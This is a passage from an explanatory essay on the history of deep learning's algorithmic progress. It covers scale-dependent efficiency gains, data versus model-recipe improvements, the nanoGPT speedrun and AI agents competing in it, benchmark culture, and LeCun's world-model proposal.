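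The experiments left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies for three improvements they had not tested: about 2-fold for *mixture-of-experts* networks (which use only a few of their many specialised parts on each token), 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a 76-fold gain, which is still 290 times too small.

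### Gains that grow with scale

The missing factor might come from improvements that are worth more on larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

C is the compute in operations, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. The formulas give the compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer's loss.

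| Compute for the transformer | Loss | Compute for an LSTM with the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.4 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁶ | 4.7 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |

This is a *scale-dependent improvement*, meaning that the gain changes with the amount of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's lead by about 2.4. But the modern transformer and the approximate 2017 version had nearly the same exponent, so the refinements since 2017 gave roughly the same small gain at every size tested. Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that a network's design hardly changed the exponent, but their language models were all recurrent.

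A change of slope also fits Kwa's observation that a graph of perplexity over time has no jump when transformers were introduced. Transformers were only moderately better at first, and their advantage grew with training compute.

The correction of Kaplan's scaling advice was scale-dependent too, though it changed only the balance between model size and text. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for its gain from the Chinchilla curve, and it gives these values:

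| Training compute | Gain from the Chinchilla balance |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

At 10¹⁹ operations the two rules lead to almost the same model, so nobody working at that scale would have noticed the error. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests that the correction took until 2022 partly for this reason and partly because finding the error required many large and expensive training runs (Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*).

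Improvements that depend on scale are a problem for small-step progress. A laboratory that tests ideas on small models and keeps the ones that help will throw away an idea that only helps large models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may make small models worse and large ones better. According to Ho's newsletter, human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

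The transformer's advantage, by contrast, was visible even at the smallest scale in the table, where it was already about six times as efficient as an LSTM. Researchers could choose it from small experiments, but could not tell from them how much it would eventually matter.

### Where 72 and 88 per cent come from

By 2023 a typical notable model used about 1.3 × 10²² operations. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to that level and estimated a total 3,360-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM.

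| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.95 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 per cent. Most of the remaining factor of 2.6 comes from mixture-of-experts, which other studies put at a factor of 2. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from better data, tokenisation, many small innovations they did not count, or errors in their own curves.

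By these figures, efficiency gains came mainly from two changes and from spending enough on computing for those changes to have a large effect. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain over the period might be only a factor of about 20, less than the factor of 32 that hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have gained in ten years. So a university group with a few chips benefited much less from the decade's algorithms than a company with a data centre did.

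### Growth of 63 per cent a year, or none

Scale-dependent gains also make it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose a company never changes the design of its mixture-of-experts transformer but uses 4.1 times as much compute each year as the year before, matching the growth rate for notable models. An LSTM would fall further behind every year because it improves more slowly as compute grows. The company's efficiency would rise by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but it would not grow when measured against an ordinary transformer, because it would always be twice the transformer's.

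Both figures are correct, and the company has invented nothing in the meantime. Byrnes argues that Epoch AI's eight-month halving time is largely an effect of this kind, because one switch in 2017 kept being counted as new progress whenever somebody trained a larger model. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that Ho's data include models of similar size from different years, which should in principle make it possible to separate the effect of scale from that of time, but added that compute and date rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy.

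### How much weight the 3,360 can bear

The curves are based on small experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. The experiments reached about 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 estimate is for about 100,000 times as much computation as was tested. Ho described an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated about as far, as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude".

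A small error in the exponents makes a large difference at that distance. Gundlach and colleagues tried making the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent narrower or wider while keeping the results at 10¹⁶ operations as measured. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes Ho's 22,000, but it is too wide for the agreement to prove much. The division of credit is more reliable, because the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total throughout.

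The LSTM may also have performed worse than it could have. The team searched for its best step size as carefully as they did for the transformers. They also tried two layers, which did worse than one, and turned off dropout, which helped. But hundreds of researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has tried to scale LSTMs. Better settings can change such comparisons. Researchers long thought that plain stochastic gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap by choosing better settings.

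A translation result from 2017 provides a rough check on the estimates for language modelling, though the tasks differ. The standard transformer scored higher on German than Google's recurrent system with about a seventh of the compute, so its efficiency gain was at least about sevenfold. For language modelling at that year's compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gain. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the transformer's gain at about 60-fold, and another study estimated 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ operations. A large gain in 2017 is therefore well supported, but the 352-fold estimate for 2023 depends on the extrapolation.

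Even if 352 is right, it measures the combined effect of several inventions. The LSTM in the comparison also lacked separately invented parts that the transformer had combined, such as residual connections and layer normalisation. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress was "more punctuated than smooth", which fits their measurements of efficiency. But those measurements don't show that the transformer's design arrived in one leap, and their experiments didn't test the intermediate steps.

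### Better data or better models

Nearly all these estimates rely on loss, which is a poor measure of improvements in data. Loss depends on which text a model has to predict, and better training text does little to help a model predict an old test set. Yet training on a carefully chosen collection of textbooks may produce a model that answers many more exam questions correctly.

In September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment through the Dwarkesh Podcast that varied both the model recipe and the training data. They took a public model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of text for each of the same years. They trained models using combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

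The newer data improved efficiency 12.0-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large. On a logarithmic scale the difference is smaller, with data accounting for 66 per cent and recipes for 34 per cent. The gains also overlap. Multiplied together, they would give a 44-fold improvement, but the measured improvement from using both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall when they combined changes to the model.

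The data improved partly because people collected more of it, but mainly because they filtered it better. GPT-2's text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, and its makers trained a separate program to predict which pages would help a model. But models trained on The Pile, a collection that added patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse on these tests than models trained on the earlier text, probably because the tests have little to do with patents.

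Patel and Han warn against concluding that seven years of work on models hardly mattered. Much of that work made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, and such benefits barely appear in a small experiment. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since a large model has room for a lot of mediocre text. Both effects would make data look more important in their experiment than it is at a leading laboratory. Their results also don't cover reinforcement learning, to which they attribute many of the gains of the previous two years.

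Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that much of the progress in data looks like something automated researchers could achieve by trial and error, training small models on different selections of text and keeping whichever selection worked best. This is a clear example of progress by small steps, and it may account for more of the overall progress than named inventions do.

Epoch AI and Byrnes had both discussed data earlier in the year. Ho thought better data and scale-dependent improvements were both important, but was not sure that either could account for the estimated gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, look too similar as programs to explain the millionfold difference in efficiency implied by Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year. Models had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data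 can explain but scale-dependent improvements can't.

Byrnes estimated that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning method had probably improved efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018. This agrees with the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han later measured. In the comments, a reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A co-author replied that the study only went up to 2023.

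Byrnes checked the estimate against a real case. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy calculated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019 and that a better model now costs $73 to train. Byrnes tentatively divided that 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for software that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 for better data. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for the largest share of the saving, at 33 per cent, followed by hardware at 28 and learning methods at 25. Byrnes has never trained a language model and wrote the post quickly, so these factors are guesses that fit the total, not measurements.

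### The nanoGPT speedrun

Since 2024, a public contest called the *nanoGPT speedrun* has recorded small steps one by one. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as fast as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The organiser's page, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), lists very few rules. Entrants may not change the stream of training text or use certain slow software settings, and they must repeat their runs enough times to rule out luck. Because everyone uses the same text, the contest does not measure gains from better data.

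On 28 May 2024, Karpathy reproduced the smallest GPT-2 in 45 minutes, which became the starting point for later speed records. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. In June, Wang (2026) reported that the AI company Recursive had set a new record of 77.34 seconds, about 35 times as fast as Karpathy's run.

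The largest single improvements among the first 21 records all came in the first six months.

| Date | Time in minutes | Speed-up | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2024 | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 | Several modern components added together |
| 6 June 2024 | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 | Better step size and rotary position markers |
| 19 November 2024 | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 | A newly released library for faster attention |
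| 6 November 2024 | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 | Extra skip connections and other adjustments |
| 4 October 2024 | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 | Muon, a new training procedure |

The best of these accounts for only 11 per cent of the total progress to March 2026, measured on a logarithmic scale. One record came only from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training, which cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes.

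The steps have become much smaller. The first 20 improvements raised the speed by an average of 15 per cent each, and the next 56 by an average of 1.3 per cent. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 and roughly estimates that each saved between half a second and four seconds. METR (2026) estimated that another 1 per cent of speed now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

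METR also sorted the records by where the ideas came from, with help from an AI model. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software gave a combined speed-up of 6.7 times, adapted ideas 3.0 times and new inventions 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, inventions account for about 14 per cent of the total speed-up. Entrants used up the known ideas first and then had to find their own. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, but a third of the later ones were.

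The speedrun's gain of more than 30-fold in two years is much larger than the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han found for six years of model recipes, and the way the speedrun works helps explain the difference. It is scored by time, so software that keeps the chips busier also improves the result. Byrnes notes that such savings are limited, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100 per cent of the time. Entrants can also tune everything to one model, one text and one kind of machine, and they started from a plain program that left out many techniques already in use elsewhere.

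Some of the gains carry over to larger models. Jordan scaled up the version of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion weights, about twelve times the size, and matched GPT-2 at that size for $233, against $576 with Karpathy's program. That is a 2.5-fold gain, compared with a gain of between three and four times for the small version. Muon carried over furthest. It saved about a fifth of the training time when it first appeared in the contest, but the makers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it, so its modest place in the table understates its importance.

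The list of records contains only successes. As METR points out, nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded each one, so the list can't show how often a small change works.

### How well AI agents find small steps

AI agents can try a change, time it and keep it if it helps, all without much supervision. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reported in March 2026 that Karpathy's agents had run 700 experiments in two days. By April, four speedrun records had each been credited to a person and an AI system. METR judged all four to be fairly shallow, but no more so than a typical human record of the time. One system, Station, discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had overlooked for months.

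The AI company Prime Intellect tested agents on a second version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of minutes and allows changes mainly to the training procedure. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990.

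People using their tools soon reached a claimed record of 2,600 steps. In August, Prime Intellect ran a harder test without internet access, so agents could not look up other entrants' ideas. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps and worked for up to about nine days. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compares 18 models.

| Model | Best result in steps | Share of the gap to the 2,600 record |
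|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Nearly all the models produced similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. They differed in how they ran their experiments. Weaker models tried an idea once and dropped it, sometimes because of a bug in their own code. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and returned to ideas that had failed earlier, since a change that does nothing in one version of the program may help in the next. Kimi K3 improved its program by deleting two features that had produced its previous record. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful individually but useful together.

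A rule of keeping only what helps immediately would have missed those pairs. The best agent succeeded by relaxing this rule a little, while still testing every combination against the same score.

METR compares the cost-effectiveness of people and agents using an *expenditure horizon*, the budget above which another dollar buys more progress from people than from AI. In July 2026, after spending more than $10,000 on agents for the original speedrun, METR estimated the horizon at between $0 and $3,000, so the agents were cost-effective for the first few improvements at most. Prime Intellect's longer runs show that the best models can keep finding improvements for days, but each run used eight expensive chips, and Prime Intellect did not compare the cost with that of human researchers.

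The contest also limits what any entrant can discover. Every test uses a model of 124 million weights, so neither people nor agents would get credit for an improvement that helps only in models a hundred times that size.

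## Why small steps accumulated in deep learning

An entrant in the nanoGPT speedrun copies the current record, changes something and finds out within minutes whether the change helped. Deep learning has grown in a similar way, but with slower feedback and much less agreement about what counts as a record. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) treats each year's papers at a large machine learning conference as a biological population. The papers use different methods (variation), later papers reuse parts of earlier ones (inheritance), and some parts spread while others die out (selection). Its example is ReLU, the rule that replaces negative sums with zero, which became common as tanh, an older, smoother rule, became rare.

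Most technologies would pass that test, including some that have barely improved in a century. Kaznatcheev and Kording explain deep learning's fast progress with a more specific idea from developmental biology.

### Changing one part without breaking the rest

Kaznatcheev and Kording think many of deep learning's most important inventions are *deconstraints*, processes that automatically adjust one part when another changes. An animal's heart, for example, has to suit the size of its body. Suppose one mutation in a thousand enlarges the body in a useful way, and one in a thousand enlarges the heart to match. If both have to happen at once, the chance is one in a million. But if the heart grows in response to signals from the rest of the body, the first mutation is enough.

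Backpropagation is the most basic reason small steps accumulated in deep learning. When a researcher adds a layer to a neural network, training with backpropagation adjusts all the other weights, so nobody has to reset them by hand. In an ordinary program, a small change to one line can make everything fail until somebody fixes the other lines that depended on it.

Researchers still have to choose some numbers that training doesn't set, such as the step size and the number of units. The best values for these *hyperparameters* depend on the network's design, so a good new design can look bad at a step size that suited the old one. In hyperparameter search, a program trains the network with many different settings and keeps the best.

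*Automatic differentiation* removed a source of mistakes. Backpropagation needs a formula for how the error responds to each weight, and researchers used to work it out with calculus and program it separately. With one weight w, an input x and a correct answer y, the error might be (wx − y)², whose slope is 2x(wx − y). A researcher who changed the error to (wx − y)⁴, to penalize large mistakes more heavily, also had to change the slope to 4x(wx − y)³. Anyone who forgot would train the network incorrectly. In 2002, Kording wrote the code for both the error and the slope by hand. Twenty years later, Kaznatcheev wrote only the error, and the software worked out the slope.

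Their list of deconstraints also includes Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and the transformer, which made it easier to spread a network over many graphics chips. Each tool spread because it helped the people who first used it. It also made the next change easier for everyone else, without anyone having to plan it that way.

Kaznatcheev and Kording acknowledge that the account is qualitative. They have not worked out exactly what passes from one paper to the next, and they did not measure whether useful inventions came faster after a deconstraint appeared. Money, chips and the number of researchers all grew over the same years and could also explain the acceleration. The tools have not made the parts independent either, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they reverted several components of a transformer together.

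Kaznatcheev and Kording suggest studying the papers that conferences rejected as well as those they accepted. That would help with the problem of hindsight.

### A contest designed by DARPA

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews, archives and publication records to trace the design of deep learning's system of selection to DARPA. Until the 1980s the agency mostly gave large grants to a few trusted researchers, with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and they judged projects partly by how nervous the speaker looked.

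In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Research groups would transcribe recordings they had never heard, and the group that got the most words right would win the grant. Entrants had to share their methods. Charles Wayne, another manager, held the first round in 1987 between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon and a statistical one from the company BBN. The statistical system, a kind linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system won easily.

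The scores showed which methods worked better, and the requirement to share methods let researchers build on each other's work. DARPA deliberately created these conditions for small improvements to accumulate, though it did not know which method would win. Defenders of planning could fairly claim this as one of their successes, and it cost far less than the robot vehicle.

Benchmarks also helped an unpopular method gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept it, or might still not have accepted it.

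### How scores narrowed the field

From the late 1980s to 2012, several families of methods competed, including decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks, and each was popular for some years. After 2013 the number of papers on neural networks rose sharply. Koch and Peterson found that the amount of work on the other families stayed roughly level, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank. They call the result a *monoculture*, the farming term for growing a single crop.

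Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks for the field's reliance on small steps. If researchers need a record score to publish, their safest course is to make a slight improvement to the current record holder. A method that needs five years to catch up would produce no papers until then. Researchers also stopped getting as much credit for methods that learned from little data. Papers in the 1990s often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which made this strength visible, but later papers mostly printed a table of accuracy scores. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power might bring smaller and smaller gains, "but at least you are guaranteed".

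*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep learning and benchmarks reinforced each other. Large networks were unusually good at raising benchmark accuracy, and it became harder to judge them by anything else because nobody could easily explain how they worked.

However, a field should drop methods that are worse, so narrowing alone doesn't prove that it made a mistake. To show that the field discarded something valuable, someone would have to put about as much work into a neglected method as went into the ones that were kept, and few people have had a reason to try.

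### The hardware lottery

A method also needs chips that can run it. Sara Hooker (2020) introduced the term *hardware lottery* for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. A good idea that arrives before suitable machines can look like a failure, which can delay work that might have built on it.

Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades because the available hardware did not suit them, but graphics chips then gave them an advantage over rival methods. A rival method that could not use Cireşan's graphics card would have needed to be about 40 times more efficient to keep up.

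Hooker worries that the hardware lottery is becoming harder to escape because manufacturers now design chips specifically for neural networks. She gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition that may lose out because its operations do not fit those chips well. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, current chips are exceptionally good at multiplying matrices, and any idea that needs something else is "at best a high-risk long shot".

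The transformer is a partial exception. It suits graphics chips better than the LSTM does, which certainly helped it spread. But it also came out well ahead of the LSTM when Gundlach and colleagues compared them by counting arithmetic operations, a measure that ignores how fast a chip performs them. So its success was not just luck, although its popularity also brought it years of tuning that the LSTM never got.

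### Whether selection keeps real improvements

If selection works, changes published as improvements should still help when other people try them. Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google tested about 50 variants of the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They implemented each variant in the same code and trained it with the same settings, keeping either the number of weights or the amount of computation about equal where possible. The standard model had 223 million weights. They scored the variants on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation.

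Most of the changes did not help. Those that did were mostly of three kinds:

- small adjustments, such as a different rule for the units or a simpler form of normalisation;
- changes that added weights or made the model slower;
- changes that somebody had originally invented in the same code.

The team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques to check that it had programmed their ideas correctly. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the new versions were correct.

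Another possibility is that some methods needed different settings. To check, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one promising design, the Universal Transformer. The best one lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the ordinary transformer's 2.182. They also argued that a really useful change should not depend on exact settings. But basic gradient descent also looked much worse than Adam until somebody found better settings, which weakens that argument.

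Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026) tested 19 modifications in a model with 1.2 billion weights. (The paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified model.) The team measured the average score on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

They first trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points. It scored 48.2, 48.2 and 48.5 per cent, so a difference of a few tenths of a point could easily be luck. Relative to that variation, six modifications looked better, six looked worse and seven made no clear difference.

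Some of the six apparent successes could have been luck. If none of the 19 changes had any effect and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent. Zhao and colleagues applied a stricter threshold to allow for this, and only two improvements passed. Softpick, which makes attention ignore words with low weights, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which changes where the network normalises its sums, gained 0.7. When the researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights, HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts.

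The larger model also gave a more encouraging result. Zhao and colleagues tried seven of the changes that had outscored the unmodified model at the smaller size, and all seven outscored it again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They trained the unmodified 3-billion-weight model only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven changes look better than they are. But the gaps are several times larger than the differences due to luck that they had measured at the smaller size, so some of these changes probably do help, by amounts too small for the first experiment to confirm. The ranking also changed. Softpick fell from first to sixth of the seven, and first place went to a combination whose gain at the smaller size could have been due to luck.

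Publication, then, is a poor filter. *Position* (2026), a paper that criticises the field's reliance on benchmarks, points out that the choice of test or of random starting point can change a result by more than the reported gain. Adoption seems to be a better filter, since few of the changes that failed in the 2021 study had been widely used. Two of the small adjustments that did help, SwiGLU and the simpler normalisation, are now so common that Zhao and colleagues' unmodified model includes both. The 2021 study may have helped to spread them, but they also reduced the compute needed in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

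These tests can't show how many good ideas the field discards, because both teams used fixed settings and fairly small models. AttnRes, a change to the connections between layers, lost 6 points in the Tencent test, although its inventors had reported benefits in a much larger model. The results also depend on which score is used. Replacing softmax with a simpler function raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but cut the average test score by 16 points, so a laboratory that selected by loss alone might have considered the change harmless.

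### Stepping stones

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think that selection towards a goal has a deeper flaw, which is that the measure of progress can lead the search away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this problem *deception*. In their maze experiment, rewarding robots for getting closer to the exit worked much worse than rewarding them for doing something new. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that deception gets worse as the goal gets more ambitious. The steps needed to reach a distant goal often look nothing like it, so measuring their closeness to the goal gives little guidance. Stanley and Lehman think it is better to collect interesting things and see where they lead.

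Their other main evidence comes from a website where people bred pictures. Secretan, Beato and colleagues explain in *Picbreeder* that a user looked at a set of variations on an image, picked the ones that seemed promising, and got a new set descended from those. Anyone could publish an image, and anyone else could continue from it. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that more than 1,000 users produced almost 10,000 images over seven years.

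Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then took images that users had found and made them targets. They ran the same kind of evolutionary program, but it now selected whatever looked most like the target. It failed to reproduce the images. People had reached those images with the program when they chose freely, so Woolley and Stanley blamed the objective.

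But the comparison was not quite fair. Picbreeder's users could find any striking image, while the program had to find a particular one that they had already found. Another thousand people starting over without a target would probably not have bred the same pictures either. The maze experiment is better evidence, because Lehman and Stanley judged both methods by whether a robot reached the same exit.

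Deep learning looks at first like a counterexample to Stanley and Lehman's argument. Koch and Peterson argue that AI progressed most dramatically after researchers gave up free exploration and began pursuing higher scores on tasks that funders and companies had chosen. AlphaFold 2 is even harder to reconcile with Stanley and Lehman's argument, since its developers set an ambitious target, used the score to guide their work and reached the target.

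Most of the field's scores, however, measured modest goals. Vaswani and colleagues wanted better translation, and BLEU was a good guide to that. No test in 2017 measured progress towards a general-purpose assistant, and if one had existed, a translation network would have scored very badly on it. The transformer, graphics chips and ImageNet were all stepping stones towards ChatGPT that researchers chose for other purposes. Deep learning therefore fits the stepping-stone account over long periods, even though researchers followed scores from one year to the next.

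Having many benchmarks also reduced the danger of deception. In the maze, a robot had only one way to survive. Neural networks did badly on large images in the 1990s, but they could still read cheques, which kept them in use. They also had help beyond benchmarks in their worst years, because the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had a sponsor that was willing to wait.

AlphaFold suggests that aiming directly at a goal can work when most of the necessary parts already exist and small gains in the score lead towards it. By 2018 most of the parts needed to predict protein shapes existed, and improving the score did bring researchers closer to the goal. But people planning research can't tell a misleading score from a reliable one until somebody gets stuck.

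### Foresight, design and coordination

Researchers make changes for a reason, whereas mutations are random. The researchers who added attention to a translation network, for example, had reason to expect that it would help with long sentences. Kaznatcheev and Kording reply that development shapes the effects of random mutations, so that a longer leg comes with the blood vessels it needs. This is a good answer to the claim that evolution works only on random changes, but it does not address intention. Basalla's comparison with dog breeding fits better because breeders, like researchers, have a purpose.

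The tests at Google and Tencent suggest that this foresight made the search much more efficient but not reliable. Experts had a reason to expect each modification to help, and most did not. Still, six of the 19 newer ones looked at least somewhat better, a far higher rate than anyone would get by altering a working program at random.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes objects to a different comparison, which likens training a network to evolution and the finished model to an animal. He separates the learning algorithm, which people write, from the trained model, which the algorithm produces. He compares the learning algorithm's code to a genome and training to the learning an animal does in its lifetime, so engineers take evolution's place as the designers. Byrnes wrote that people had invented and understood every well-known learning algorithm,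 and that none had come from automated search.

His reason is that automated design suits things that are very complicated but need little computing power to run, such as a program that recognises trucks. But learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles, and each trial can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

Byrnes was writing when GPT-3 was the most prominent language model, and the claim about automated search needs some updating. One of the designs that Narang and colleagues tested, the Evolved Transformer, came from a program that bred variants of the original transformer. It scored 10.8 on summarising, compared with 17.8 for the ordinary transformer. But another automated search produced ReLU², which squares the output of ReLU, and this was among the seven changes that scored higher in the Tencent team's larger model. AI agents have since set records in the nanoGPT speedrun. They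 use small models, so each trial takes less compute and part of Byrnes's argument does not apply to them. None of this amounts to discovering a whole learning algorithm from scratch, so the main point still holds for the systems in this history.

Deliberate design is consistent with the small-step account, because people can design every change to an algorithm without anyone planning the course of those changes over thirty years. Byrnes's description of ordinary engineering includes borrowing available techniques, trial and error, and repeated testing.

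The more serious difficulty is that companies now organise much of the search. Koch and Peterson put US government spending on AI research in 2022 at more than $6 billion, and spending by Google, Microsoft and Meta at $20 billion or more. Companies increasingly write the tests as well. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) studied 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 organisations. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, 63 per cent of which appeared in only one organisation's announcements. Of the people who wrote benchmarks published that year, 49 per cent worked in industry and 33 per cent at universities.

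DARPA's contest worked because every team took the same test and the sponsor did the scoring. When a company picks a different set of tests for each announcement, the result is closer to advertising. But Baack and colleagues looked only at public announcements, and companies may select their methods much more strictly in private.

It has also become harder for researchers to build on each other's work. OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code for its main models after GPT-3. Meta partly reversed this by releasing Llama in 2023, as DeepSeek did with R1 in 2025, so outsiders can still build on fairly recent work. They can also test small changes cheaply, as the speedrun shows. But a researcher whose idea works only in a very large model now has to persuade one of the few organisations that can afford to train one. This is closer to how DARPA awarded grants before 1985 than to an open contest.

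## Current plans for a different route: LeCun and Sutton

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think language models are a dead end. A field that rewards the next benchmark record offers little to researchers who think this about its leading method, but both men are eminent enough to raise money for an alternative. LeCun built the networks that read cheques in the 1990s. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in favour of methods that improve with more computing power. Each published a plan in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

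### LeCun's six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, begins with a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. Self-driving systems had had far more practice by then and, in his view, were still much less reliable. His explanation is that the teenager already has a *world model*, an internal model of how things behave, and can foresee that taking a bend too fast will end in a skid. A robot that followed his design would choose an action like this:

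1. The *perception* module estimates the current state of the world from the robot's sensors.
2. The *actor* proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The *world model* predicts the states that those actions would lead to, and the *short-term memory* stores them.
4. The *cost* module gives each predicted state a number for how bad it is. Part of this module is fixed, like pain or hunger in an animal, and part learns to predict future costs.
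5. The actor changes its proposal to lower the cost, carries out the first action and starts again.

The sixth module, the *configurator*, sets up the other five for the task at hand and divides a long task into subgoals.

Backpropagation can do much of step 5 by calculating how the cost would change with each action instead of with each weight. The arithmetic that trains a network can also improve a plan. Control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s. LeCun wrote that others had already proposed almost all of his ideas, and that he was offering a way to fit them together.

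### Predicting a description instead of pixels

LeCun wants the world model to learn mostly by watching. A language model can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. A program that has to predict every pixel also wastes computation on details like leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond, which are unpredictable and rarely matter.

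His solution is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns what the program can see, x, into a list of numbers, s_x. Another encoder turns the missing part, y, into a list s_y. A predictor then tries to work out s_y from s_x:

error = distance between s_y and Pred(s_x, z)

Suppose x is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road and y is what happens next. The description s_y can record the car's position and speed and leave out the trees. The extra variable z stands for what x does not determine, here whether the car goes left or right. Trying different values of z gives a set of plausible futures.

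The system could make perfect predictions without learning anything if both encoders produced a list of zeros for every video. Researchers call this *collapse*. To prevent it, LeCun requires s_x and s_y to keep as much information as possible about the videos. He also limits the information in z, because otherwise z could contain the answer and the predictor could make no use of x.

### From still images to a robot arm

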